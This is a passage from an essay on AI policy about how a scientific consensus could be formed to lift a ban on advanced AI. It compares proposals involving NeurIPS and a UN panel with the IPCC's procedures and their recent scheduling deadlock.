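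When the ban could end depends heavily on how "broad" is defined. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more. A rule that lifted the ban only when four-fifths of such experts put the risk below 12% would therefore have kept it in place, even though 12% is a very high limit. Supporters can reply that the bar should be high for something that nobody can undo, and opponents that experts may never agree about a technology that nobody is allowed to build.

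Somebody would also have to announce that a consensus exists. Before the UN panel took shape, Bommasani found no established way to form a scientific consensus on AI policy. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, do this, since it drew more than 16,000 people in 2024 and has a strong reputation among scientists. He acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry funding, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules could deal with this. However, its existing rules protect paper reviews, and a declaration that could end a worldwide ban would attract far more pressure than those reviews do.

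### What consensus costs the climate panel

Bommasani takes as a model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate science for governments since 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects the authors by expertise, region, gender and discipline. The authors try to reach agreement through repeated discussion rather than voting. When they are uncertain or can't agree, they use standard terms tied to ranges of probability. Lead authors must also record scientifically valid views that don't fit the consensus, according to slides of the rules published by ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists.

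Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The IPCC's principles ask them to use their "best endeavours to reach consensus". If they fail, the panel has to explain the differing views and record them on request. This procedure produces a text that 195 governments have all accepted, which no report on AI has achieved. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) credit the IPCC's assessments with providing the scientific foundation for the Paris Agreement. They also point out that line-by-line approval is slow, brings political negotiation into scientific summaries, and lets governments influence what those summaries emphasise or soften.

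A requirement that no government object is hard to meet when there are 195 of them. If each independently had only a 1% chance of objecting to a sentence, the chance that none objected would be 14%.

*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that IPCC members had argued for nearly three years about when to publish the next assessment. Many want it ready before governments review their progress under the Paris Agreement in late 2028. Others, including India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China, want more time, and argue that a rushed process would exclude scientists from countries with fewer resources.

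Governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a schedule for the climate science reports at a meeting in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). The meeting overran, which made it hard for small delegations to stay, and the chair suspended it. Others had asked for more time on behalf of the least developed countries, whose group said it was disappointed. News.at's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* reports that governments have since postponed the question to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The longer they fail to agree, the less likely the reports are to appear before the 2028 review, so the countries that want a later date can get one without winning a vote.

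A cycle like the IPCC's, with an assessment every five to seven years, would also be far too slow for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow about 380-fold in five years. In the year between the UN panel's reports, it would grow three- to eightfold.

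Velasco and colleagues describe an older arrangement that keeps science further from negotiation. Since 1955 a UN committee has assessed the effects of atomic radiation without setting limits, and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings to shape their standards. An AI panel could similarly publish its members' full range of estimates quickly, without asking governments to approve each line, and leave the limit on risk to a body with authority to set one. Governments would still have to agree on how that body votes and what happens if it reaches no decision. If it required consensus, a few governments could block a decision indefinitely. That would keep a ban in place if companies needed approval to build, or let them keep building if the body had to approve a halt.
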